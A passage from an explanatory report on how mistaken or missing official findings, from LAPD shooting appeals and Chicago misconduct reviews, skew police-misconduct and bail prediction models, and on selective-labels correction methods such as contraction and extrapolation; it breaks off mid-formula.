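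By March 2022, 34 officers had been disciplined. Thirteen received official reprimands, 20 received suspensions, and one lost their job. Two others resigned before the city could impose a penalty, and three were waiting for a hearing.

| Possible label for a bad shooting | Officers with that label |
|---|---|
| The commission found it out of policy | 66 |
| The department investigated a complaint | 59 |
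| The department sustained an allegation | 40 |
| The department had imposed discipline by March 2022 | 34 |
| The out-of-policy finding still stood in March 2022 | 48 |

Every row covers the same officers and the same shots, but a developer who used discipline as the label would have about half as many positive cases as one who used the commission's finding. Discipline also depends on matters other than the shooting, such as whether the officer resigned first.

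The 48 officers in the last row include the 40 with sustained allegations and eight others who had no sustained allegation and received no discipline, but who had not overturned the commission's finding. Whether the shootings by those eight count as misconduct depends on which official decision the developer chooses.

### Eighteen appeals and eighteen reversals

To contest a suspension of up to 22 days, an officer can ask for a hearing before a Board of Rights, a three-member panel that decides guilt and recommends a penalty. The chief may reduce the penalty but not increase it. The officer can instead file an administrative appeal with a hearing examiner, but only by admitting guilt and arguing solely about the penalty. An admission in the file may therefore partly reflect the officer's choice of procedure.

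Seven officers in the Inspector General's report appealed their penalties. Four received a lighter penalty, one received the same penalty, and two cases were still pending.

The city's agreement with the police union gives officers a separate appeal against the out-of-policy finding itself when the chief has ordered retraining or issued a notice to correct deficiencies. A hearing examiner makes a recommendation, and the chief accepts or rejects it. Eighteen of the 66 officers used this appeal. In every case, the examiner recommended a finding of "not guilty" and the chief agreed.

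Twelve of the 18 had taken part in the same incident, which LAPD's *SB 1421* page of released files identifies as the May 2017 shooting of Anthony Soderberg. Soderberg was a burglary suspect who fired at officers from inside a house. Officers fired again after the first exchange of gunfire, and the commission faulted 38 of the rounds. The other six appeals came from five incidents.

The 12 appeals probably depended on much the same facts, so the record is closer to six wins out of six than to 18 out of 18. The 95% interval for the success rate would be about 81% to 100% with 18 independent wins, but 54% to 100% with six.

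Even that wider interval applies only to cases like the ones officers appealed, and those were unusual. Every complaint the chief opened led to a sustained allegation, but none of the 18 officers who appealed had one, so they must all have come from the 29 officers against whom the chief had decided not to open a complaint. The chief had already treated their shootings as a matter for retraining, and the chief's office then had the final say on their appeals.

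If all 18 reversals were correct, the commission was wrong about at least 27% of the 66 officers. It may have been wrong about far fewer if the examiners were too lenient. The reversals provide no estimate of how often it was wrong about the other 48 or about the officers it cleared.

How a case reaches a disciplinary hearing can matter a great deal. *Board of Rights Statistical Overview, 2019-2020* (Los Angeles Police Commission, Office of the Inspector General, 2021) covers 185 hearings, called boards, that dealt with all kinds of misconduct and closed between 2016 and 2020. In 126 of them, the chief wanted to dismiss the officer and had to send the case to a board. In the other 59, the officer chose to contest a lesser penalty.

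| Outcome | Chief sent the case | Officer chose the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Not guilty | 17 (13%) | 11 (19%) |
| Lighter penalty | 42 (33%) | 35 (59%) |
| Same penalty | 66 (52%) | 10 (17%) |
| Heavier penalty | 0 | 2 (3%) |
| Outside the legal time limit | 1 (1%) | 1 (2%) |
| Total | 126 | 59 |

Officers got a better outcome than the chief had proposed in 47% of the cases the chief sent and 78% of the cases officers chose to bring. This may be because officers are good at picking cases they can win. But the two groups also faced different penalties, and a panel may find it easier to shorten a suspension than to refuse a dismissal.

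Since 2019, many officers have also been able to choose a panel of three civilians instead of the traditional two senior officers and one civilian, and they did so 82% of the time. When the chief wanted to dismiss an officer, civilian panels agreed in four of 15 cases and traditional panels in eight of 14. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, officers can influence the label by choosing who decides their case.

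### Two official answers about the same shots

In April 2020, LAPD Officer Toni McBride shot Daniel Hernandez, who was walking towards police with a box cutter after crashing a truck into other vehicles. McBride fired six shots, in pairs, and the last two hit Hernandez as he rolled on the ground. LAist's *Police Commission Finds Fatal LAPD Shooting Partially Violated Policy* reported that the police chief had recommended ruling all six shots within policy. In December 2020, the Police Commission ruled that the first four shots were within policy and the last two were not.

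McBride had to retrain but kept her job. The Inspector General's 2022 report says a shooting with matching details led to no discipline, and it records no appeal. But McBride appealed, and in September 2024 a hearing examiner overturned the commission's ruling. The Los Angeles Times' *Reversal clears LAPD officer faulted for firing two extra bullets* (2024) reports that the department will now treat all six shots as within policy and remove any mention of the earlier decision from her personnel file. State law keeps the examiner's name secret, and the city has not published the reasons for the reversal.

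The commission repeated its original ruling when the newspaper asked about the reversal. The two bodies therefore disagree about the fifth and sixth shots, and the rules help explain why. LAPD's *Adjudication of Categorical Use of Force Incidents* makes the commission's findings final within the review process but leaves officers' other appeal rights intact. In 2016, the Inspector General wrote that nothing could overturn those findings and that an acquittal by a Board of Rights would cancel only the penalty. In 2022, the same office reported 18 successful appeals against findings.

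The reversal may have changed the published figures. The Inspector General listed 14 officers with out-of-policy findings for shootings in 2020, while the department's later year-end review gives 13. McBride's appeal would account for the difference, but the two counts may also cover slightly different sets of shootings.

### When the person harmed wants another review

The appeals described above are for officers. People whom the police shoot, or their relatives, can complain to the department or sue the city. Hernandez's family sued, and they cite a forensic pathologist who believes that the last two shots killed him. A federal appeals court rejected their federal claim, and in 2024 they were pursuing the case in state court. But courts judge legal liability, so a win for the family would not by itself change the finding about department policy.

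The 2022 report gives some idea of what happens when someone other than the chief asks for an investigation. Members of the public complained about 22 of the 29 officers against whom the chief had opened no case. The department sustained allegations against three of the 22, and all three received a reprimand. By comparison, it sustained allegations against all 37 officers the chief had chosen to investigate.

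In all 59 cases, the commission had already ruled that the officer's use of lethal force broke policy. The chief presumably picked the more serious cases, which would explain some of the gap. The gap would also arise if investigators took the chief's decision not to open a complaint as a signal. The 22 included all 12 officers from the Soderberg incident, and the department sustained allegations against three of the other 10. A model trained on sustained complaints could do well by predicting which shootings the chief would want investigated, without learning much about the shootings themselves.

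In welfare-fraud investigations, a wrong finding of fraud harms the recipient, so a right of appeal gives recipients a way to correct the errors that cause the most concern. Suppose a benefits office wrongly accuses 80 recipients of fraud, and those who appeal win 90% of the time. If all 80 appeal, only eight wrong findings remain. If one in ten appeals, about 73 remain, and even a perfect appeal panel would leave 72.

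The remaining errors may also be less evenly spread than the original ones. Recipients who speak the official language well, or who have a lawyer's help, may be more likely to appeal. Appeals would then remove a larger share of the wrong findings against them than of those against other people. Rotterdam's fraud model had language skills among its inputs, so a similar model could learn this difference in appeals as if it were a difference in fraud. This is an inference from how such models learn, not evidence of what happened in Rotterdam.

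In 2026, a Los Angeles charter reform commission proposed letting the City Council send Board of Rights decisions back and ultimately override them, which would create a way to challenge a decision for being too lenient. The Los Angeles Police Commission (2026) objected that the proposal did not specify how such vetoes would work or what they would mean for due process. According to the Miami Herald's *Inside the Police Commission's fight to retain its civilian oversight role* (2026), the council was reviewing the proposals in June and could put them to voters that November. Even with this power, the council could not correct most false clearances, because a Board of Rights hears a case only after the chief has found misconduct.

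### Training before and after an appeal

A model trained on the commission's original findings would learn from all 66 adverse rulings, including any that were mistaken. A model trained on the records as they stood in March 2022 would learn from only 48, because appeals had changed the other 18 to clearances. The first model would learn the commission's view of what breaks policy, while what the second learned would also reflect the examiners' views and officers' decisions about whether to appeal.

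Suppose two officers fire their guns under the same conditions and the commission faults both. One appeals and wins, while the other accepts retraining. After the appeal, the records give the same conduct opposite labels. If nothing in the files predicts who appeals, such reversals add noise and lower the rate of misconduct the model predicts. If officers in some units get better advice from the union, the model could learn that the same shooting is more acceptable in those units.

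The Soderberg incident would have an outsized influence on either model because it supplies 12 of the 66 adverse findings. A model trained on the verdicts from before the appeals would learn to treat the incident's details as strong signs of a bad shooting, while a model trained on the verdicts from after them would treat the same details as signs of a proper one. If a developer split the data by officer, some of the 12 findings could end up in the training set and others in the test set. The model could then get the test cases right by recognising the incident, so its score would exaggerate how well it judges new shootings. Keeping each incident entirely in one set would avoid this.

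Removing an overturned finding from a personnel file changes the model's inputs as well as its labels. After a reversal like McBride's, a model that uses officers' disciplinary histories, as Charlotte's did, would be trained on a clean label for the shooting and would later assess the officer using a cleaner history. The reversal removes an error from both the label and the history if it was right, and adds one to both if it was wrong.

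Training language models raises a further problem because their input can include the reasons in a file. The commission must explain in writing why it departs from the chief's recommendation, but the examiner's reasons for clearing McBride are not public. A developer who used the available documents and the final label could train a model to answer that two shots did not break policy when its input contains an argument that they did. The model might learn to discount that kind of argument, although no published experiment has tested this on police files.

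Appeals can also increase a model's incentive to ignore the evidence. In the invented department, a model that always answered "cleared" would match 95% of the verdicts before the appeals and 96.2% afterwards. A model that always answered correctly would match 93% and 93.4%. The appeals removed more errors than they added, yet they widened the first model's lead from 2 percentage points to 2.8.

Training only on appealed cases may not avoid these problems, even though a second person has examined each case. In Los Angeles, that would have produced 18 examples with the same answer, and a model could match all of them by always favoring the officer.

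## What did Chicago's misconduct models learn from the city's findings?

Chicago provides the closest direct test of whether a model inherits its reviewers' mistakes, because the city changed how it reviewed complaints partway through the study period. In late 2015, a video showing police officer Jason Van Dyke shooting Laquan McDonald, a Black teenager, became public. A federal civil-rights investigation followed, and a court-supervised agreement later required the police department to adopt an early intervention system. Stoddard and colleagues helped build one and used the department's records to study how well misconduct models work.

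The data cover 2010 to 2018 and contain 113,768 records, one for each active officer in each year. Each record describes the officer's previous five years, including complaints, reported force, arrests, stops, attendance and assignments. The label is 1 if, during the next two years, the officer did something that led to a sustained on-duty complaint, and 0 otherwise. On-duty complaints here are about harm done during police work, such as excessive force, an improper search or verbal abuse. Car crashes, which made up much of Charlotte's adverse class, do not count. Since the city sustained only 3.1% of on-duty complaints, fewer than 2% of the records are labeled 1.

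The model uses gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Stoddard and colleagues split the officers at random into three groups, trained the model on two groups and made predictions for the third, then rotated the groups until every officer had a prediction from a model trained only on other officers. They repeated this with ten different splits and averaged the results.

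The model ranked an officer who later had a sustained complaint above one who did not 75.2% of the time. Among the 1% of officers with the highest predicted risk, 12.3% later had a sustained complaint, 6.7 times the average rate. The top 5% included 22% of all the officers who later had one, so flagging only that 5% would have missed the other 78%.

### Two models from two periods

Chicago's police began wearing body cameras in mid-2016. In 2017, a new agency, the Civilian Office of Police Accountability, took over investigating the most serious complaints. The number of sustained on-duty complaints had been fairly steady since 2010 but rose from 2017 onwards. Over the same period, the public filed fewer complaints and officers reported less force. Officers might have underreported some force, but they also reported fewer uses of firearms, which are much harder to conceal. Stoddard and colleagues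 conclude that misconduct probably did not increase and that reviewers were catching more of it.

About 1.4% of the earlier records have a positive label, compared with 2.6% of the later ones, which gives a rough idea of how much the earlier reviewers missed. If misconduct did not increase and reviewers never wrongly condemned anyone, the earlier reviewers missed at least 46% of the officers who committed misconduct, even if the later reviewers missed nobody. If the later reviewers missed half, the earlier ones missed at least 73%.

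Stoddard and colleagues trained an early model on two-year outcome periods ending by 2016 and a late model on periods ending in 2017 or later. They applied both to the officers on the force in 2017, flagged each model's top 2%, and checked which officers had a sustained complaint over the next two years.

| Flagged by | Officers | Later sustained complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 66 | 27.3% |
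| Late model only | 181 | 22.1% |
| Early model only | 181 | 6.1% |
| Neither model | 11,885 | 2.4% |
| All officers | 12,313 | 2.9% |

Each model flagged 247 officers, but only 66 were on both lists. The late model flagged about 58 officers who went on to have a sustained complaint. Training on the older findings halved that number, to about 29 for the early model.

The early model was still much better than chance, since almost 12% of the officers it flagged later had a sustained complaint, four times the average rate. Stoddard and colleagues call measurement error "a concern but not a fatal one".

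This is less reassuring for the 181 officers whom only the early model flagged. Their rate of 6.1% amounts to 11 people, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 11%, so as a group they may have been hardly riskier than their colleagues. The economist Steven Davis calls this the "glass half empty" reading in *Can We Predict Police Misconduct*, a Hoover Institution interview with Jens Ludwig, who co-wrote the study. Officers who believe a poor model might flag them wrongly have a reason to change how they work to avoid being flagged.

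### Was it really the findings?

Models trained on old records often do worse on new ones simply because the world has changed. To see how much this mattered, Stoddard and colleagues repeated the comparison for off-duty complaints, which include domestic incidents and drug or alcohol problems. This label counts every complaint, whether or not the city sustained it, so a change in how reviewers decide should make little difference.

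| Share of flagged officers with the outcome | Early model | Late model |
|---|---|---|
| Off-duty complaint of any kind | 21.9% | 25.9% |
| Sustained on-duty complaint | 11.7% | 23.5% |

The late model did slightly better on off-duty complaints, which suggests some ordinary drift, but that drift is too small to explain why it did twice as well on sustained on-duty complaints.

The late model also had more positive labels to learn from. The earlier-mentioned test with randomly erased labels makes this an unlikely explanation.

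That test also suggests that the earlier reviewers missed some officers' misconduct far more often than others'. If they had overlooked misconduct evenly across the force, their findings would have resembled the later findings with some positives erased at random, and the early model should have done about as well as the models trained on those altered findings. It did worse, but that could also be because reviewers began to sustain different kinds of complaint after the reforms, in which case the older findings may have reflected a different standard.

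Separate evidence suggests that the older errors were systematic. In *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct*, Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues (2021) used the staggered arrival of cameras in Chicago's 22 police districts to study their effect. After cameras arrived, reviewers recorded fewer "not sustained" findings and more "sustained" ones, and racial disparities in the "not sustained" findings faded. Between 2011 and 2015, the city sustained 1.6% of complaints from Black residents, compared with 2.6% of all complaints.

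The misconduct models use the officer's assignment, though not the complainant's race. Complaints came disproportionately from the south and west of the city, where more residents belong to minorities. An early model could therefore have learned that complaints against officers in those districts seldom lead to anything, but nobody has tested whether it did.

### Using findings to grade findings

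As in Charlotte, the late model was graded on findings from the same reviewers who produced its training labels. None of these checks removes that advantage, so some of the model's lead may come from having learned the reviewers' habits. The off-duty comparison cannot show whether it did, because the off-duty label does not depend on findings.

The label-error equation shows what the experiment can measure. For officers with the same features X,

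early prediction ≈ E[Y* | X] + E[Δ_early | X]

late prediction ≈ E[Y* | X] + E[Δ_late | X]

If the link between officers' features and their true conduct stayed the same, subtracting one from the other leaves

E[Δ_early − Δ_late | X]

The comparison can't detect errors common to both periods. If an officer's clout offered as much protection in 2018 as in 2012, both models would rank well-connected officers too low, and both would look correct when checked against the later findings. The experiment therefore shows that the reforms changed the label error enough to matter, but it doesn't estimate how much error remained, so "not fatal" applies only to the error that the reforms removed.

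Some error probably remained. According to Stoddard and colleagues, the new agency keeps only about a fifth of the complaints it receives and sends the rest to the police department to investigate. Many of the later findings are therefore still the department's verdicts on its own officers.

The study also assumes that reviewers never sustain a false complaint. When Davis raised this in the interview, Ludwig agreed that it was an assumption and said the reforms had reduced missed misconduct "on net" but could also have led to some wrongly sustained complaints. If reviewers became too harsh towards certain officers after the scandal, the late model would have learned to flag those officers, and the test would have rewarded it for doing so.

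The study's check for racial bias among officers depends on the same findings. The on-duty model flagged 2.1% of white officers and 1.5% of Black officers, although 1.6% of white officers and 2.1% of Black officers later had a sustained complaint. By that measure, the model flags too few Black officers. But if reviewers sustain complaints against Black officers more readily, the error may be in the findings rather than the model.

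### Complaints that the city did not sustain

Complaints without an adverse finding are another way to judge how much the findings leave out. If investigators reliably separated true complaints from false ones, the complaints they did not sustain would be mostly false and should do little to predict an officer's future.

Stoddard and colleagues built two models for Chicago from complaint histories alone, one using every complaint and the other using only sustained complaints. The 5% of officers ranked highest by the first model included 16.1% of those who later had a sustained on-duty complaint, compared with 8.6% for the second model and 5% for random selection. The policy brief *Understanding and Improving Early Intervention Systems* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) describes flags based on sustained complaints alone as "not much better than random guessing".

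They also compared two simple rules that need no model. One flagged every officer with a sustained complaint in the past five years, about 7% of the force. The other flagged the same number of officers, those with the most complaints of any kind. They then repeated both exercises with public data from New York, which cover about 175,000 officer-years from 2015 to 2019.

| | Chicago | New York |
|---|---|---|
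| **Share with a later sustained complaint** | | |
| All officers | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Officers with a past sustained complaint | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| Officers with the most complaints | 4.9% | 10.8% |
| **Share of later cases found by flagging 5%** | | |
| Model using only sustained complaints | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Model using all complaints | 16.1% | 18.6% |

In both cities, counting complaints worked better than looking for officers whom reviewers had already found at fault. Using findings as training labels also added little. A Chicago model trained to predict any on-duty complaint, sustained or not, scored 0.741 at predicting sustained ones, compared with 0.752 for the model trained specifically on sustained complaints.

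These results fit the idea that many unsustained complaints describe real misconduct, but they do not show how many. Sustained complaints are so rare that most officers have none, so a model could not use findings to rank those officers, even if every finding were correct. A finding may also change the officer's behaviour. Rozema and Schanzenbach (2023), in *Does Discipline Decrease Police Misconduct*, found strong evidence that Chicago officers commit less misconduct after a complaint against them is sustained, which would make a past finding a weaker warning sign. Investigators who know that an officer has many complaints may also be more willing to believe the next one.

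### Risky officers or busy ones?

A patrol officer who makes several arrests a week has more chances to attract a complaint than an officer who works at a desk. Police organisations and some researchers have long argued that complaints mostly measure how hard an officer works. If they are right, a model that relies on complaint counts will flag the most active officers and discourage them from doing their jobs.

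Stoddard and colleagues found that activity and assignment together explained 41% of the variation in the on-duty model's risk scores, compared with 67% for the model that predicted any on-duty complaint. The difference counts in favour of the city's findings, because it suggests that investigators filter out some of the complaints that come with busier work.

Stoddard and colleagues then calculated the score expected from each officer's activity and assignment, subtracted it from the actual score, and flagged the officers with the largest excess. Of the 632 officers a year the original model flagged, 456 stayed on the list. Of the 176 who dropped off, 10% had a later sustained complaint, compared with 6.3% of the 176 who replaced them. The researchers take this to mean that adjusting for activity makes the model less accurate.

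The large overlap is good evidence that the model does more than pick out busy officers. The accuracy comparison is weaker evidence, because busy officers would have more sustained complaints even if they behaved no worse in each encounter. A fairer test would compare misconduct per arrest or per stop.

*Good Cop, Bad Cop* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2018) addressed the same objection by following Chicago officers who moved between districts. Across 780 arrivals, the gap between the newcomers' complaint records elsewhere and those of their new colleagues predicted the gap after the move almost one for one (coefficient 0.98, standard error 0.17). If an officer's complaints were a product of the district, they should have changed after the move.

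An officer who moves to a new district could still bring along a habit of making many arrests. So Rozema and Schanzenbach also looked at allegations unrelated to encounters on patrol. Compared with the average officer, the 1% with the worst record of civilian complaints later received about twice as many internal allegations, such as neglect of duty, and about four times as many allegations about off-duty behaviour, such as drunk driving or domestic violence. Hard work is unlikely to explain either difference.

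### Lawsuits as an outside check

All of Stoddard and colleagues' Chicago results for on-duty misconduct use the city's findings to judge which predictions were right. Rozema and Schanzenbach instead tested whether complaints from 2002 to 2008 predicted civil-rights lawsuits from 2009 to 2014. The outcome of a lawsuit depends on a court or a settlement, not on the people who investigate complaints. They adjusted each officer's complaint count for district, period, age and experience, and moved the less reliable estimates closer to the average.

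For the 80% of officers with the lowest adjusted complaint counts, complaints had no relationship with later lawsuits, but the risk rose steeply among those with the highest counts. Officers in the top 1% generated almost five times as many payouts as the average officer and more than four times the total damages. The city had sustained only 2.4% of the civilian complaints in these data, so nearly all the complaints used to predict lawsuits were ones it had not upheld.

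Complaint records were not public until late 2015, so lawyers could not have used them to choose which officers to sue. Lawyers are also usually paid a share of the award, so they tend to take cases with large potential damages, and payouts are therefore likely to reflect serious harm.

Payouts are an imperfect measure of misconduct. A city may settle a weak case to avoid the cost of a trial, and legal protections for officers leave some victims with nothing. Jurors may also share the reviewers' tendency to believe the police. Payouts are still useful because at least some of their errors have different causes from those in complaint findings, so a model cannot do well on both just by learning the reviewers' habits.

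Stoddard and colleagues ran a similar check in New York, predicting which officers would be named in a lawsuit that cost at least $50,000. When each model flagged 5% of officers, the one that used all complaints found 24.2% of the officers named in such lawsuits, and the one that used only sustained complaints found 15%. They could not run this check in Chicago because the department had not tracked lawsuits consistently. As a result, nobody has tested the early and late models against an outcome that the city's reviewers did not decide.

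In Rozema and Schanzenbach's data, about 55% of investigations ended without a finding against the officer because nobody signed a sworn statement. At the time, an investigation could not proceed until the person complaining had signed one, with a warning about the penalties for perjury. The unsworn complaints predicted later lawsuits just as well as the sworn ones did, so the requirement does not seem to have screened out mostly false complaints.

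Whether someone signed also depended partly on who handled the complaint. Jordan and Kim (2025), in *Strengthening police oversight*, report that Chicago assigned complaints to supervising investigators almost at random, and that some supervisors obtained sworn statements more often than others. These differences would mostly add noise to the labels, since the assignment had little to do with the officer's record. Differences between complainants could distort the labels more, because if people in some neighbourhoods were more afraid to sign, officers who worked there would have cleaner labels for the same conduct.

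## How do selective-labels methods recover missing outcomes?

Even if its reviewers were perfect, Chicago would have no findings on misconduct that nobody reported. Statisticians have studied this kind of gap mostly in bail decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial. The court learns whether defendants would come back only if they are released, so a developer who wants to predict failures to appear has no outcomes for those who were detained.

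Money also affects which outcomes go missing. Liu and colleagues, in their work on prediction in social systems, point out that a defendant who can't raise the bail a judge sets may stay in jail. The missing outcomes then belong disproportionately to poor defendants as well as to those who looked risky.

Let D be 1 if the defendant goes free and 0 otherwise, and let Y* be 1 if the defendant would fail to appear when free. The court's file contains

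Y = D × Y*

The methods below try to learn about Y* for everyone from cases where D is 1, taking the recorded outcomes as correct.

### Why reweighting fails

One method is to count some released defendants more than once. If judges release half of the defendants with a certain criminal record, each released defendant with that record counts twice, once for themselves and once for a detained defendant with the same record. Each released case gets a weight of 1/π(X), where π(X) is the share of defendants with features X whom judges release. The weighted average of their outcomes is correct if judges rely only on recorded features and chance, and if they release at least some defendants of every kind.

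But judges also meet the defendant. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Fifty bring a relative to the hearing, and 10% of them would fail to appear if released. The other fifty come alone, and 50% of them would fail to appear. The judge notices who brought a relative, but nobody records it in the file. The judge releases 40 of the accompanied defendants and 10 of the others.

Nine of these 50 released defendants fail to appear, or 18%. Reweighting counts each of the 50 twice to represent all 100, so the estimate is still 18%. The true rate for all 100 is 30%, because 42% of the detained defendants would have failed to appear. Adding a million more cases of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but leave it at about 18%.

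The other condition can fail too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some offenders may not be eligible for bail at all. If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, π(X) is zero and there is nobody to reweight. (The paper's own remedy relies on cases where experts consistently agree.)

### Contraction

Judges differ in leniency, and a stricter judge's missing outcomes may be on record for similar defendants who went before a more lenient one. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this to compare models with judges in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their method, contraction, starts with the most lenient judge's decisions and makes them stricter:

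1. Find the judge with the highest release rate. Suppose this judge saw 100 defendants and released 90, of whom 27 failed to appear.
2. Have the model rank those 90 by predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until the release rate matches the one to be compared. If a stricter judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, remove ten. Suppose seven of the ten had failed to appear.
4. Count the failures among the remaining 80 and divide by all 100 cases. Here that gives 20/100, or 20%.

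If 23 of every 100 defendants who go before the stricter judge are released and then fail to appear, the model's failure-to-appear rate is three percentage points lower at the same release rate. Both rates are out of all 100 defendants, so anyone detained is counted as not having failed to appear.

Contraction doesn't require guessing how any detained defendant would have behaved, because the outcomes of all 80 remaining defendants are on record. It therefore works even when judges act on information that nobody recorded. But the court must assign defendants to judges at random, or nearly so. If the lenient judge mostly hears shoplifting cases and the stricter one mostly hears robberies, the three-point difference may come from the defendants.

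The method also needs one very lenient judge, because it can remove defendants from the group that judge released but can't add any. If the judge released 90% of defendants, the method can test a model that would release 80% or 85%, but not one that would release 95%. Only that judge's cases count towards the model's score. With 100 of them, the 95% confidence interval around the 20% failure rate runs from about 13% to 29%, so the model's apparent advantage could easily be luck.

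Contraction also keeps in jail the ten defendants whom the lenient judge detained, even though the model might have released some of them. Suppose the model could choose freely among all 100 and would detain 14 of the 90 and only six of the ten. If nine of those 14 had failed to appear, 18 known failures remain. The four newly released defendants could add between zero and four more, so the model's true failure rate is between 18% and 22%.

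*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) describes contraction as returning a single point from the range consistent with the data. In this example the whole range is below the judge's 23%, so the comparison still holds, leaving chance aside. It would no longer hold if the model and the lenient judge disagreed about many more people.

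*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic. It notes that researchers who applied contraction to bail data found that algorithms could outperform some judges at reducing reoffending. More formal methods have followed. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with clarifying and improving such heuristics and applying the results in a real criminal-justice setting.

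### Extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone

Contraction tests a trained model at release rates that some judge has already reached. Training a model for all defendants also requires information about those whom even lenient judges detain. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) begin with an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everybody. If the court assigns cases at random, the misconduct rate among the defendants this judge releases is close to the rate for all defendants.

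No such judge exists, so they follow the trend across the judges who do. An invented example with three judges shows the idea.

| Share of defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| 70% | 27% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 33% |

The misconduct rate among released defendants rises by two percentage points for every ten-point increase in the release rate, so extending the straight line to a release rate of 100% gives a misconduct rate of 33%. The most lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, and 31% of those commit misconduct. The extrapolation therefore implies that 51% of the defendants this judge detained would have committed misconduct if released, since 0.9 × 31% + 0.1 × 51% = 33%.

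An overall rate is not yet a model, but for a linear model a few more averages are enough. The best coefficients are

β = E[XX′]⁻¹ E[XY*]

E[XX′] describes how the recorded features relate to one another, and the developer can calculate it from everyone's files. E[XY*] describes how each feature relates to misconduct, so it depends on the missing outcomes. For a feature such as a prior felony conviction, it is the share of all defendants who both have such a conviction and would commit misconduct if released. Arnold and colleagues calculate that share among each judge's released defendants and extrapolate it to a release rate of 100%, as in the table, so they don't have to fill in any individual's outcome.

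They applied the method to arraignments in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released 72% of defendants, and 30% of those released committed misconduct, meaning they failed to appear or were rearrested. Judges were assigned almost at random within a given court and time period. Some released 85% or more of their defendants, so the method had to extrapolate only a fairly short distance to a release rate of 100%.

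A conventional model, trained on released defendants with 12 features that did not include race, had an average squared error of 0.24. Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced that error by about 12.5%. But Arnold and colleagues calculated the errors from the same extrapolated averages, so the size of the improvement also depends on the trend continuing as they assumed.

The correction barely changed a racial gap in the scores. Among defendants with the same true potential for misconduct, the conventional model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than white ones. The gap came from the inputs. If past policing was harsher on Black residents, for example, a Black defendant may have more prior convictions than an equally risky white defendant. For a linear model, the gap is

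Δ_race = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + …

Each Γ is the racial difference in one input among equally risky defendants, and each β is the model's weight on that input. Arnold and colleagues subtracted the racial difference from each input and retrained the model. The gap disappeared, and the error was still 12.1% below the conventional model's. They note that the method uses race explicitly, which could create its own legal problem.

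This result matters for police models, which often use past findings as inputs. Recovering the missing outcomes would not remove an unfair difference in officers' disciplinary histories.

The method assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding who goes free. This would be false if, for example, lenient judges also gave better advice about court dates, because their defendants would then miss fewer of them. The method also assumes that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges. It allows judges to disagree about who is risky, so a lenient judge need not release everyone a stricter judge would.

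In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the random assignment of judges to test their decisions for racial discrimination. White defendants in New York were more likely to be released before trial than Black defendants, and they attributed two-thirds of that gap to the disparate impact of release decisions, not to differences in the risk of misconduct.

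### Limiting what the judge could have known

A developer who distrusts the trend can calculate a range instead. In the invented example, the most lenient judge released 90% of defendants, and 31% of those committed misconduct, which is 27.9% of all the judge's defendants. Anywhere from none to all of the other 10% might have committed misconduct if released, so the true overall rate lies between 27.9% and 37.9%. The width of such a range always equals the share of cases whose outcomes are missing.

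Rambachan and colleagues narrow the range by limiting how different unseen cases can be. For cases with features x, they define

δ(x) = P(Y* = 1 | D = 0, x) − P(Y* = 1 | D = 1, x)

This is the rate in unseen cases minus the rate in seen ones. If μ₁(x) is the rate in seen cases and π₀(x) is the share of cases that go unseen, the true rate is

μ*(x) = μ₁(x) + π₀(x)δ(x)

Reweighting assumes that δ(x) is zero. With no assumption, δ(x) can take any value that keeps the unseen rate between 0% and 100%. Between these extremes, the developer chooses lower and upper limits for δ(x), which give a range for the true rate.

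For the 100 defendants with identical files, the estimated range depends heavily on the developer's assumption. Half of them went free, and 18% of those failed to appear. With no assumption, the overall rate could be anywhere from 9% to 59%. If the developer assumes that detained defendants would fail at least as often as released ones but at most twice as often, the range shrinks to between 18% and 27%, which excludes the true rate of 30%. Raising the limit to three times as often gives a range of 18% to 36%, which includes the true rate. As with the bank's rejected applicants, the developer cannot tell from the cases on record which limit is right.

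Other methods require researchers to judge how strongly hidden information could have swayed past decisions. Rambachan and colleagues think this is hard when people made the decisions, and prefer to ask how different the missing outcomes could be from the observed ones. They also show how to derive limits on that difference from other evidence. When judges are assigned at random, researchers can derive limits without extending a trend, because the true rate has to fit every judge's results.

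A proxy, a related outcome recorded for everyone, can also help. Suppose a bank wants to know how many rejected applicants would have defaulted on a loan, and it can see which applicants defaulted on a credit card. The two outcomes match for 85% of accepted applicants. Among rejected applicants, 10% defaulted on a card. If the two outcomes would also match for 85% of them, then between 5% and 25% would have defaulted on the loan.

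Rambachan and colleagues tested their framework on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. Changing the assumptions about hidden information substantially changed which applicants the model rated as high or low risk. If the researchers had ignored hidden information, they would have found the bank's benchmark score more accurate for higher-income applicants. They calculated how much hidden information it would take to eliminate that difference, so that lending experts can judge whether that much is plausible.

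### Adding facts from outside the data

Outcomes are also missing in medicine when doctors test only some patients for a disease. Researchers often know roughly how common the disease is among tested and untested people combined. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) builds this kind of knowledge into a model of both the illness and the doctor's decision to test.

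In their model, each patient has a risk score

r = Xβ_Y + Z

where Z stands for what the doctor can see but the records leave out, such as how ill the patient looks. The chance of disease rises with r. The chance of a test rises with

αr + Xβ_Δ

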